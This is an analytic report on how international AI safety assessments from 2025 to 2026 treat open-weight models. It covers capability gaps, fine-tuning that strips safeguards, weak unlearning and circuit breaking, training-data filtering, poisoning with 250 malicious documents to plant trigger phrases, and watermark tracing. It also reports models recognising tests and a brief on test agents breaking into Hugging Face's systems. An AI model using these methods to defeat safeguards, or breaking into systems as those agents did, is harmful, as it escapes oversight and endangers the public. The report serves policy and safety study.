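| Epoch AI, February 2025 | Difficult mathematics problems | 29 percentage points |
| Stanford HAI, February 2025 | Users' preferences between answers | 1.70% |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that run on a consumer graphics card | A year or less |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | An index of many benchmarks | 3.5 months |

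### Why the choice of test changes the answer

The figures from February 2025 differ most. In the Stanford report, open models appear to have almost caught up, while on Epoch AI's page o1 beats the best downloadable model by 20 or 29 points. This is partly because Epoch AI compared o1 with Microsoft's Phi-4, the best open model on these tests before R1 appeared. The tests also measure different things. Both models can answer most questions people ask a chatbot, so voters often see little difference between them, but the gap is clearer on hard science and mathematics problems.

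Developers can also prepare for well-known tests. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that the leading Chinese developers of open models focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading closed American ones, because they want to appear close behind. It adds that it would be naive to attribute their success to this, since the models are "genuinely strong". Some open models do much worse on unusual tests, which are harder to prepare for. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level on WeirdML, a set of unfamiliar programming tasks. A later analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on tests whose questions developers could not see.

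None of these estimates measures the gap in dangerous abilities. An open-weight model could be three months behind closed models in general and a year behind in virology, or the other way round. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss compared open and closed models directly on biology, which came closer to what a government would need to know.

### Less time to prepare

A narrower gap shortens what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time governments have to respond before a dangerous ability reaches open models. Epoch AI described the gap in similar terms in its 2024 report, which TIME quotes.

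For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, with its extra protections, on 22 May 2025. Governments would have had until May 2026 to prepare for an equally capable model that anyone could download if open models trailed by a year, but only until early September 2025 if they trailed by 3.5 months. Some defences take much longer than 3.5 months to put in place. A government that wants companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA may need to pass a law, and hospitals may need months to replace vulnerable software.

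The warning time may be even shorter, because it is counted from when a closed model gains an ability, while officials can act only after someone has noticed it. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4 scored 138.3 without extended reasoning, slightly below the version of R1 that DeepSeek released six days later. Either there was almost no warning time for a model of this kind, or the index is a poor measure of the abilities that worried Anthropic.

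Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on withholding some models, told TIME that if the gap widened, governments could concentrate on closed models, where dangerous abilities would appear first and which are easier to regulate. If it narrowed, she said, governments would have to think much harder about whether, how and when to regulate open models, with no central body to regulate. The update highlights that the gap has narrowed but does not discuss how much time remains or what anyone should do with it.

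### Harm from modified image models

The Second Key Update's most concrete evidence of harm concerns images. It reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material online, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and an academic paper by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt on tools for making sexual deepfakes.

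This evidence differs in kind from the evidence on biological weapons. The biological studies test knowledge and written plans, which are still a long way from an attack. Abusive images are harmful in themselves, offenders need no further skills once a model has generated them, and child-protection organisations can find them. Offenders already modify models to produce these images, so no one has to guess whether they would.

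Like the January report's evidence on such images, this evidence does not show how much of the material offenders would have made by other means. It is also weak evidence about weapons, because a model that can draw a convincing picture may not be able to help with virology. The narrowing gap has little to do with this harm. Offenders do not need one of the most capable models, and NTIA had noted in 2024 that they used fairly small ones. A policy that restricted only the release of the most advanced models would therefore do almost nothing about this problem.

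People have modified text models too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Transformer counted hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss within months of its release. These numbers show that removing safeguards is easy and popular, but some people do it for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction or avoiding needless refusals. A count of modified models is therefore much weaker evidence of harm than the images.

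### Making a finished model forget

Anyone who downloads a model can switch off any filter that runs alongside it, so researchers have tried to build protection into the weights. One method is unlearning, which the January report had already found unreliable. The Second Key Update reports that people can reverse current unlearning techniques by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples.

Unlearning is easy to reverse because it tends to hide knowledge beneath a shallow change in behaviour. Further training can restore that knowledge much faster than it could teach the subject from the beginning, just as someone who once spoke French relearns it faster than a beginner learns it.

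The update's figure describes many techniques but not the strongest, which hold up somewhat better but are still weak. Casper and colleagues write that inventors of new defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. (In each step, the program processes a small batch of text and adjusts the weights.) Defences that last longer usually make the model less fluent or less knowledgeable. The difference between the inventors' results and the outside tests is a good reason to distrust a developer's claims about the tamper resistance of its own models.

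A related approach changes how a model represents ideas internally. Researchers find the patterns of activity that correspond to a concept such as violence or abuse, and suppress or scramble them. One such technique, circuit breaking, trains a model to keep its representations of harmless text the same but shift those of harmful text in an unrelated direction, so that it cannot produce a useful answer. According to the update, people who know how to fine-tune a model can often reverse these changes too.

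*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that the protection from circuit breaking quickly stopped working when models were fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text that was not specifically about biology. A company that fine-tunes a protected model on its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident, without knowing it had done so.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

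The update presents a third method as more promising. In this method, developers remove harmful topics from the data before training, so that the model never learns them. Its main evidence is *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered data. To filter the data, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. In a milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the final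 phase and restored about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing required.

The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general knowledge, reading and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

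To test whether the protection would last, the team attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subject. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the earlier methods tested for comparison. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not weaken them either. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject because the model never learned it and so has no hidden knowledge to recover.

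O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They think the main obstacle may be finding good training material. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need, so this remains a plausible guess.

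### What filtering does not solve

A model can use information in its prompt even if it did not learn that information in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without AI, so the model might add little. That argument is less reassuring when a model can search through hundreds of papers and combine them, as ChatGPT Agent did in SecureBio's tests.

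The method also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other teams removed offensive text from training data and found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with crimes, from almost any text. Hacking poses a different problem, because the knowledge that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps a programmer fix it. The update warns that removing it would make a model less useful and less profitable.

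It is also unclear whether the result holds for the models that matter most, because the ones in the experiment were small, text-only and weaker than other open models of their size. A larger model might piece together the missing knowledge from the harmless documents that remain. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but its own comparison found no noticeable effect on biological ability. Casper and colleagues think the details of a filter may explain the different results, but developers rarely publish how much they removed, so outsiders cannot check.

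The update's claim that filtering "can more robustly prevent misuse of open-weight models" goes further than this research supports. In the experiment, filtered models answered fewer questions correctly and took longer to retrain, but nobody tried to misuse them.

### Why the writers called the protections immature

The Second Key Update concludes that technical protections for open-weight models "remain immature", citing an earlier version of the paper by Casper and colleagues, which lists 16 unsolved technical problems. The sources are closely connected. Stephen Casper helped write the update and co-led *Deep Ignorance*. Bengio and Sören Mindermann, another of the update's writers, co-authored the paper on unsolved problems. Calling their own field immature does not flatter these researchers, though they may also hope it will bring more funding.

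The verdict is still well supported. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm as a test before release. There is no standard set of such tests. Researchers mostly study fine-tuning, although other ways of altering a model can also weaken its safeguards. A defence that stops one kind of attack often fails against another.

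Calling these methods "immature" may be too optimistic, since it implies that they will become reliable. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can hope only to make tampering harder, and the paper says it is unclear whether they can make it hard enough to matter. The Transformer article acknowledges the same weaknesses but argues that it is far too early to give up on these methods.

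The update reports that even on closed models, skilled attackers given ten attempts get past the safeguards about half the time. It proposes several layers of defence, so that one can stop what another lets through: training, filters and monitoring during use, tools for tracing misuse afterwards, and society's ability to withstand harm. With an open-weight model, the user can remove the filters and nobody monitors the requests. Protection then depends mostly on training, which fine-tuning can undermine, and on society's defences, which the update leaves to the 2026 report.

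Company policies do not make up for the weak safeguards. The update lists 12 companies with published frameworks for managing severe risks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. The list includes Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, which had released some of the strongest open-weight models.

### Tracing models after release

Developers who cannot control a released model may still be able to recognise it. Investigators who know which model someone used to cause harm can warn others about it or ask hosting sites to remove it. The update describes this as especially important for open-weight models because they circulate through many channels, from Hugging Face to dark web forums.

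The simplest method is to train a model to state its name and version when asked, but anyone can retrain it to say something else. A watermark in the model's weights is more durable. Casper and colleagues write that developers can either teach the model an unusual response to a secret prompt or add a faint pattern to its parameters that someone with the key can detect. Both are harder to remove than a signal that a separate program adds to each answer, because a user can turn that program off. However, making a watermark harder to destroy also makes it easier to notice.

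Researchers can also trace models that have no mark. Fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights only slightly, so statistical tests can show whether two models share an ancestor. Some researchers have reconstructed whole family trees this way. This is useful because many people may handle an open model, and any of them could add a hidden flaw. The update reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave in response to particular phrases.

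Tracing does not stop anyone from using a model, and methods that examine the weights work only if investigators can obtain the weights. If an offender runs a model at home and shares only the images, investigators have nothing to examine unless the watermark also appears in the images. The January report had judged robust watermarks of that kind infeasible for open models.

The update also raises the privacy concern that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research or ordinary users. How serious this is depends on what the mark identifies. If every copy of a model carries the same mark, it reveals which model someone used but nothing about the person. A developer who instead gave each downloader a slightly different copy could trace a misused copy to whoever first obtained it, but would have to keep a record of everyone who downloaded the model. Many people choose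 open-weight models so that no company can watch what they do.

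## February 2026: the second full report treats open weights as a risk-management problem

The second full report appeared on 3 February 2026, ten weeks after the Second Key Update, and covers research from before December 2025. Its six-page section on open-weight models (Section 3.4) therefore adds little new evidence, but it sets out the arguments more fully. It also raises but does not answer the question of whether some open-weight models should face special requirements, such as stricter testing before release, or get special exemptions, for example from reporting rules.

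### Benefits for people with fewer resources

Few people in poorer regions can afford to train a leading model, so they risk missing out on the benefits of AI unless someone shares a finished one. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues call open weights "critical for enabling global majority participation in AI development". ("Global majority" is a collective term for the peoples of Africa, Asia and Latin America, who make up most of humanity.)

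Section 3.4 gives no figures on how many people in these regions use open-weight models. Elsewhere, the report estimates that probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI at all in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The 2025 report's section on the global research divide described obstacles that remain even when a model is free, such as the cost of chips. The 2026 report has no such section, so readers learn about the benefit but not the main reasons to doubt its size.

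The writers repeat that wider scrutiny makes it more likely that someone will find a harmful flaw, but add that there is no guarantee.

### Misuse that is harder to prevent and trace

The executive summary gives the familiar reasons for concern, which are irreversible release, removable safeguards and use outside monitored settings.

Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned about highly motivated attackers, because many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. But lack of skill is a weaker barrier than their section suggests, because an unskilled user can download one of the thousands of versions that other people have already modified.

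The section also explains why attackers might practise on an open model to find a closed model's weaknesses. Flaws are harder to find in a closed model because its provider monitors and limits what attackers do.

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model and causes harm with it. Legislators could assign responsibility to the original developer, the person who modified the model, the site that hosted it or the person who used it. The choice would affect how willing developers are to publish their models.

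Keeping the weights private does not remove these dangers, because someone may steal the weights. A thief would get one of the most capable models, possibly without any of the precautions a developer can take before an open release. The report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, though leaks had happened. According to the report, companies could make some security improvements quickly, but securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years.

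### Precautions before and after release

In section 3.4, Bengio and colleagues emphasise the gap in evidence on whether technical protections prevent misuse in practice. They are as sceptical as in the November update, but one of their claims goes too far. They write that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning "10 times more effectively" than protections that developers add later. The claim appears to describe an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, in which models trained on filtered data withstood ten times as much retraining. This resistance slows attackers but does not stop those who keep retraining the model.

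The section also repeats the estimate from Bengio's November update that open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, although its own chart caption gives the delay as about a year.

Some of the precautions the report lists take effect only after release. Hosting sites can delete models that people have modified to cause harm, and companies that build on a model can report incidents. Before release, a developer can give auditors full access to the model, or share it with progressively larger groups. Sharing in stages lets the developer stop if an early group finds something dangerous, as long as nobody in that group has leaked the weights.

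### Marginal risk becomes "one approach"

In January 2025, Bengio reported a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness in terms of marginal risk. Section 3.4 of the 2026 report presents marginal risk as "one approach" and claims no consensus. It calls the approach complex in practice because a model's effects after release are hard to estimate and depend on the context. The executive summary, which announced the consensus in 2025, no longer mentions marginal risk.

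Section 3.4 does not report a dispute either, so experts may still have agreed. The writing group still included Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Elizabeth Seger, who came from both sides of the earlier debate. But a government that wanted to base its rules on marginal risk could cite only the 2025 report, not section 3.4, as evidence that experts agreed.

The 2026 report gives more prominence to the warning that small increases in risk can add up, including it in the key points as well as the body of the section. In the 2025 report, it appeared only in the body. The 2025 report also advised correcting this serious weakness in the method by setting a stable limit first. Section 3.4 of the 2026 report does not repeat that advice, though it refers readers to the section on risk-management practices.

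The 2025 report had also urged policymakers to seek evidence of marginal risk, because most research did not measure it. Section 3.4 does not list this gap, although researchers had not closed it.

### What changed besides the chapter

The section on open weights moved from the end of the chapter on risks in the 2025 report to the chapter on risk management in the 2026 report, where it sits between technical safeguards and societal resilience. The move itself changed little. Both sections discuss risks and precautions, and both contain the same sentence saying that nobody can withdraw all copies of a model. The 2026 section is two pages shorter, but the rest of the report was also cut, so open weights take up about 4% of the main text in each edition.

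The narrower scope made more difference. Because the 2026 report covers only "emerging risks", its table of contents no longer lists sections on market concentration, the global divide in AI research, bias, privacy, copyright or the environment. Open release affects several of these topics, and the section on open weights also no longer includes some of the related arguments.

| Subject | January 2025, section 2.4 | February 2026, section 3.4 |
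|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | A "high-level consensus" | "One approach", complex in practice |
| Small risks that add up | A warning in the body, with advice to set a stable limit first | A warning in the key points and the body, without that advice |
| Main evidence gap | The effect on competition | Whether technical protections work in practice |
| Flaws that products inherit | Bias, weaknesses to attack, evading monitoring | Weaknesses to attack, evading monitoring |
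| Fake sexual images | Evidence of harm from open image models | No mention |
| Regulation | Weigh the good and bad effects of regulating release | Open question whether open models need special rules or exemptions |
| Overall verdict on open release | None | None |

The biggest omission is competition, which Section 3.4 does not discuss, although it mentions commercial benefits. Bengio had credited open weights with "strong benefits in transparency, competition, and concentration" in at least part of the AI industry, while warning that they might strengthen large companies in the long run. Someone who read only the 2026 edition would see fewer reasons to hesitate before restricting open models.

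Section 3.4 also leaves out some evidence that would support restriction, namely the 2025 section's evidence on fake sexual images, the best-documented harm from open release. It refers readers to the report's chapter on misuse instead.

The report's topics therefore shifted towards misuse of the most capable models, while the overall judgement stayed the same. A supporter of open models could reasonably object that an assessment of emerging risks alone is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that AI also has significant benefits, and say they narrowed the scope partly because emerging risks are especially uncertain. The report's structure is not evidence of any other motive.

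### Openly available tools for biology

The report's most specific numbers on openness are in its section on biological and chemical risks and concern specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins. Bengio and colleagues write that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of these were fully open source. They also cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

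The first two figures come from the Global Risk Index, a 2025 study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the researchers found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, in eight categories such as protein engineering and vaccine design. They selected 57 leading tools and assessed factors including how each could contribute to misuse and how mature and available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were rated "Red", which indicates high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case assessment.

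The 23% is only 13 of the 57 tools, and the 61.5% is eight of those 13, so one open tool more or less would change the second figure by almost eight percentage points. The researchers chose the 57 partly for variety, so the figures do not show how common dangerous tools are across biology. Open tools were also more likely to be rated Red because availability counted towards the rating.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that 82.5% of the 57 tools in the index had at least one open-source component, and that there was no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was. This suggests that developers did not generally keep the more dangerous tools more private, although a sample of 57 may be too small to reveal a weak relationship.

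The figure on safeguards appears to come from the research group Epoch AI. Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had safeguards such as filtered training data or access controls, though the most capable models tended to have more. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* later examined 1,196 models and found documented safeguards in 3.2%. The leading language models accounted for over half of these, and only 1.4% of the other models had documented safeguards.

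Epoch AI's newer survey also conflicts with the safety report's statement that most biological AI tools are open-weight, because it found public weights for only about 23% of models. The two sources may define a tool differently, and Epoch AI could have introduced errors by using language models to extract most of its data from papers.

Weights also matter less for these tools than for chatbots, because someone with both the training code and the data could sometimes train a working copy without the original weights. About 46% of the models had public training data and 28% had public training code, and many biological tools need only modest computing power, according to Zakaria. A policy that covered only the release of weights would not prevent this kind of copying.

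It is uncertain how much these tools add to the danger. Many of their designs fail in the laboratory. Researchers have used a biological model to generate a significantly modified virus, but it infects bacteria, not people. AI agents can now operate specialised tools for users who give them instructions in ordinary language, but there is little research on how much this helps beginners. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND says that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. Guerra is more concerned about open-source tools and data, including those from universities, than about the proprietary ones that drug companies use.

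Bengio and colleagues describe the choice for governments as whether to restrict such tools or actively support their development for beneficial purposes. Either way, companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used. But Zakaria notes that Microsoft researchers found AI-designed sequences that could get past existing checks, which prompted work on better ones. The design stage is harder to supervise. *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* points out that researchers can use leading protein-engineering models in a web browser, and that the results may not trigger any licensing or reporting requirement.

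### Hacking outside any oversight

The report's section on cyberattacks says attackers can avoid AI companies' account bans and request filters by using capable open-weight models, which let them work "entirely offline and outside any oversight".

The report does not establish how much harm this causes. It concludes that AI has mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, and that its effect on the number of attacks is unknown. The official press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), adds that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill attackers need. A seller who builds such a tool on an open-weight model does not rely on an account that an AI company could close.

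The same section also gives a good argument against broad restrictions. Defenders need many of the abilities that attackers want, such as finding software flaws automatically, so Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad limits could slow the spread of defensive tools and weaken national security. Defenders are already at a disadvantage because a hospital or power company needs tools it can rely on, and there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools. Attackers can use whatever works. An open-weight model may be cheaper for the hospital, but it doesn't solve the problem of checking quality.

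### The evidence dilemma and irreversible release

Bengio and colleagues say that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI advances faster than researchers can gather evidence about its effects. Governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that are difficult to remove later, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Section 3.4 does not use the term, but the dilemma is especially hard for open-weight models because a release cannot be undone. A government can repeal a restriction that proves unnecessary, although the delay has drawbacks. If evidence of harm emerges after an open release, people can use it only to make better decisions later and to strengthen society's defences.

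Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is harmless, releasing it now brings 12 units of benefit, while releasing it after six months of testing brings only 6. If it is dangerous, it brings no benefit. Publishing its weights would cause 100 units of harm, but a hosted version would cause only 10 before the developer shut it down. Suppose also that the tests always give the right answer. The expected results are:

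| Decision | Open-weight release | Hosted release |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 100 = 0.8 | 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 10 = 9.8 |
| Test for six months first | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |

Given the same model and uncertainty, it is better to launch the hosted version immediately but to test before publishing the weights. Immediate release is the better choice only if the chance of danger is below about 6% for open weights, or about 38% for the hosted version.

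Waiting helps less when tests are unreliable, and the report says reliable testing has become harder. Models more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Waiting also achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Some safety research requires access to the weights, so a long delay can also hold up evidence from that research unless the developer gives researchers private access.

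Closed models can provide some of the missing evidence during what NTIA called the "policymaking runway". AISI similarly describes this period as time for cyber defenders with access to the most capable closed systems to prepare.

### "Responsible openness" and the absence of the United States

The report came out shortly before India hosted the AI Impact Summit, and India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the report's three forewords. Vaishnaw lists "[r]esponsible openness of AI models" among the essentials for India and the Global South, along with fair access to computing power and data, and international cooperation. The other two forewords, by Bengio and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, do not mention open models.

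Vaishnaw does not define "responsible openness". It could mean publishing weights only after thorough tests, or sharing models with selected institutions, which would affect misuse very differently. A foreword is a political statement, not a scientific finding. But Vaishnaw's mention of computing power and data points to obstacles that section 3.4 does not discuss.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries nominated members of its Expert Advisory Panel. These are the same countries as in 2025, minus the United States. Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the report, and said it had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one.

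The reason is unclear. The US Department of Commerce, whose official Saif Khan had been on the 2025 panel, did not respond to a request for comment. The US government may have objected to the report's content, or the decision may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international agreements. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. No one has reported a link between the decision and the report's treatment of open weights.

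The United States' absence from the panel had little effect on the expertise behind the report. The panel gave only technical feedback, many of the writers work at American universities, and companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commented on drafts. Its absence matters more for what governments do next. An international limit on open release would achieve little without both the United States, which is home to the leading developers of closed models, and China, which stayed on the panel and whose companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

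Some prominent scientists also reject the concerns behind much of this work. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has called warnings that AI threatens human existence "complete B.S." Bengio responds that opinion and theory drove the debate in 2023, but people are now having a "much more mature discussion". The report claims "a high degree of convergence" among its contributors on its core findings that AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown, and risk management is improving but insufficient. Someone could accept all three findings and still favour publishing the weights of most models.

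## March to December 2026: later assessments and new evidence

The February report covers research from before December 2025, so it does not include the most capable models of 2026. No third Key Update had followed by June. The Australian government's page on the second one, last revised on 1 June 2026, still describes it as the second of two. In July, the United Nations' scientific panel and an international group of researchers convened by Singapore both published assessments that discuss open-weight models.

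### The UN panel's case for open weights

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess AI regularly. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Two come from the United States and two from China, the countries whose companies develop almost all the leading models. Like the safety reports, the panel's assessments may inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military uses. The panel wrote its *Preliminary Report* (2026) for a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

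The safety reports' main argument for open weights is that few people can afford to train a model. The panel adds that a country relying on foreign models may lose control over the models' safeguards and how well the models suit local needs. If its developers download a model instead, sensitive data can stay in the country and the foreign company cannot revoke access. The safety reports treat the permanence of a release mainly as a danger, but it also protects users such as a health ministry that has built a service on a downloaded model.

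The panel's examples of what open weights make possible are systems in the global South that predict crop yields and help interpret medical images. Like Bengio and colleagues, the panel does not say how many people there use open-weight models. But it brings back some reasons for doubt that the February report omitted: a quarter of the world's population is offline, and a free model is of little use without chips, data and trained staff.

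According to the panel, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and their safeguards may not detect local kinds of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Local developers can fine-tune an open-weight model to address these problems, although fine-tuning can also weaken its existing safeguards.

### What the panel says about control

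The panel compares four kinds of model by how well the developer can limit misuse. It rates this ability "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models and "almost none" for open-weight, open-source and openly developed models. The panel therefore agrees with the February report that publishing the weights is the decisive step, and that also releasing code and data makes little difference to misuse. It goes too far in stating that outsiders have no control over a proprietary model, since some companies let customers fine-tune their models through a hosted service.

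The panel warns of a "safety and security gap" between open and closed models, and considers it important to address this gap as open-weight models reach abilities that could threaten national infrastructure. For these abilities, it cites publications by Anthropic and Mozilla about a closed-weight model, so the warning is a forecast about open-weight models and is not based on tests of them.

The panel returns to two subjects that the February report's section on open weights had dropped. One is child sexual abuse material. Offenders can fine-tune open models to produce it. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, but the panel does not say how many came from open models.

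The other is concentration of power. The panel describes how a few firms control chips, cloud computing and the leading models, and says that open and closed models involve different trade-offs for access, transparency and security. It doesn't estimate how much open weights reduce this concentration.

The panel also reports that people can fine-tune even small open-source models to be as persuasive as the most capable models. In the research it cites, extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. An overall capability gap of several months may therefore provide no warning time for persuasion.

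Marginal risk, already less prominent in the February report, is absent from the panel's discussion of open models. The panel cites the 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues that set out the method for assessing it, but only to support the point that developers cannot monitor open models. The panel may have lacked space, because its main discussion of open models is one page long. That page also calls models such as Llama and R1 "open-source", as the interim report did, although the panel's comparison distinguishes "open-source" from "open-weight".

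The panel says that researchers consistently call for thorough safety tests before publication, and that the UN could help coordinate common standards. The February report similarly advises developers to evaluate risks before release. Like the safety reports, the panel does not say whether open release does more good than harm.

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a short brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. The panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), does not mention open weights. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. If a similar agent ran on an open-weight model, the developer could not stop it, and only the people running that copy could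 try. The panel plans further briefs, and its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

### Research priorities from the Singapore meeting

A May 2026 conference on AI safety research in Singapore led to a report that July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The report describes itself as a complement to the International AI Safety Report, with a focus on what scientists should study. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and is explicitly not a policy document.

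The Singapore group's contributors overlap heavily with those of the safety reports. Bengio sat on the steering committee, and two of the three lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had worked on the November update. Agreement between the documents is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be. However, the Singapore group included someone from Alibaba, which had not reviewed either full safety report. Nobody from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI is on the group's list of contributors.

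The group treats the safety of open-weight models as one of its most urgent research priorities. Besides the familiar reasons, it points out that the risks cross borders, and concludes that countries share an interest in managing misuse. It acknowledges that the models are useful for research and customisation.

The group wants developers to test, before release, what a model could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It calls careful filtering of the training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". This summarizes the evidence better than the February report's claim about filtering, because it does not imply that filtering stops a determined attacker. The group also wants tools for tracing harmful models to their origin after release.

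The Singapore Consensus now has a separate section on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The group added the section because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough, and it considers resilience especially important once a model's weights are public.

The group also writes that open-weight models are "implicated in many misuse incidents", but its executive summary gives no number and no comparison with closed models. Investigators often cannot tell which model an offender used, so open-weight models' true share of incidents could be larger or smaller than their share of known cases.

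### Novices in the laboratory

According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the February report described substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk from biological weapons. Later that month, two studies of novices gave governments better evidence.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run from June to August 2025. The researchers assigned 153 novices either to use language models or to rely on the internet for laboratory tasks that together represented a complex virology workflow. They registered their plan in advance and used blinding.

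Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet. That is about four people in one group and five in the other, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

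The researchers also combined the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it. People with AI probably also got further through the tasks they did not finish.

This trial was much larger than Anthropic's in 2024, but so few people completed the workflow that it could still have missed an important benefit. By a standard calculation, with groups of this size and a 6.6% success rate without AI, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the rate to about 22%. The result is good evidence against a dramatic benefit from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

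### Novices at the computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to security. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had language models. Participants had up to 13 hours to work on the most difficult problems.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available. The experts had used only the internet, so this does not show that novices with AI would outperform experts with AI.

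Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. If novices can get the same help from a closed-weight model, publishing the weights of an equally capable one adds less danger. The finding supports the February report's doubts about safeguards and fits the UN panel's judgement that developers of closed models have the most control but still not enough.

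### Why the two results are compatible

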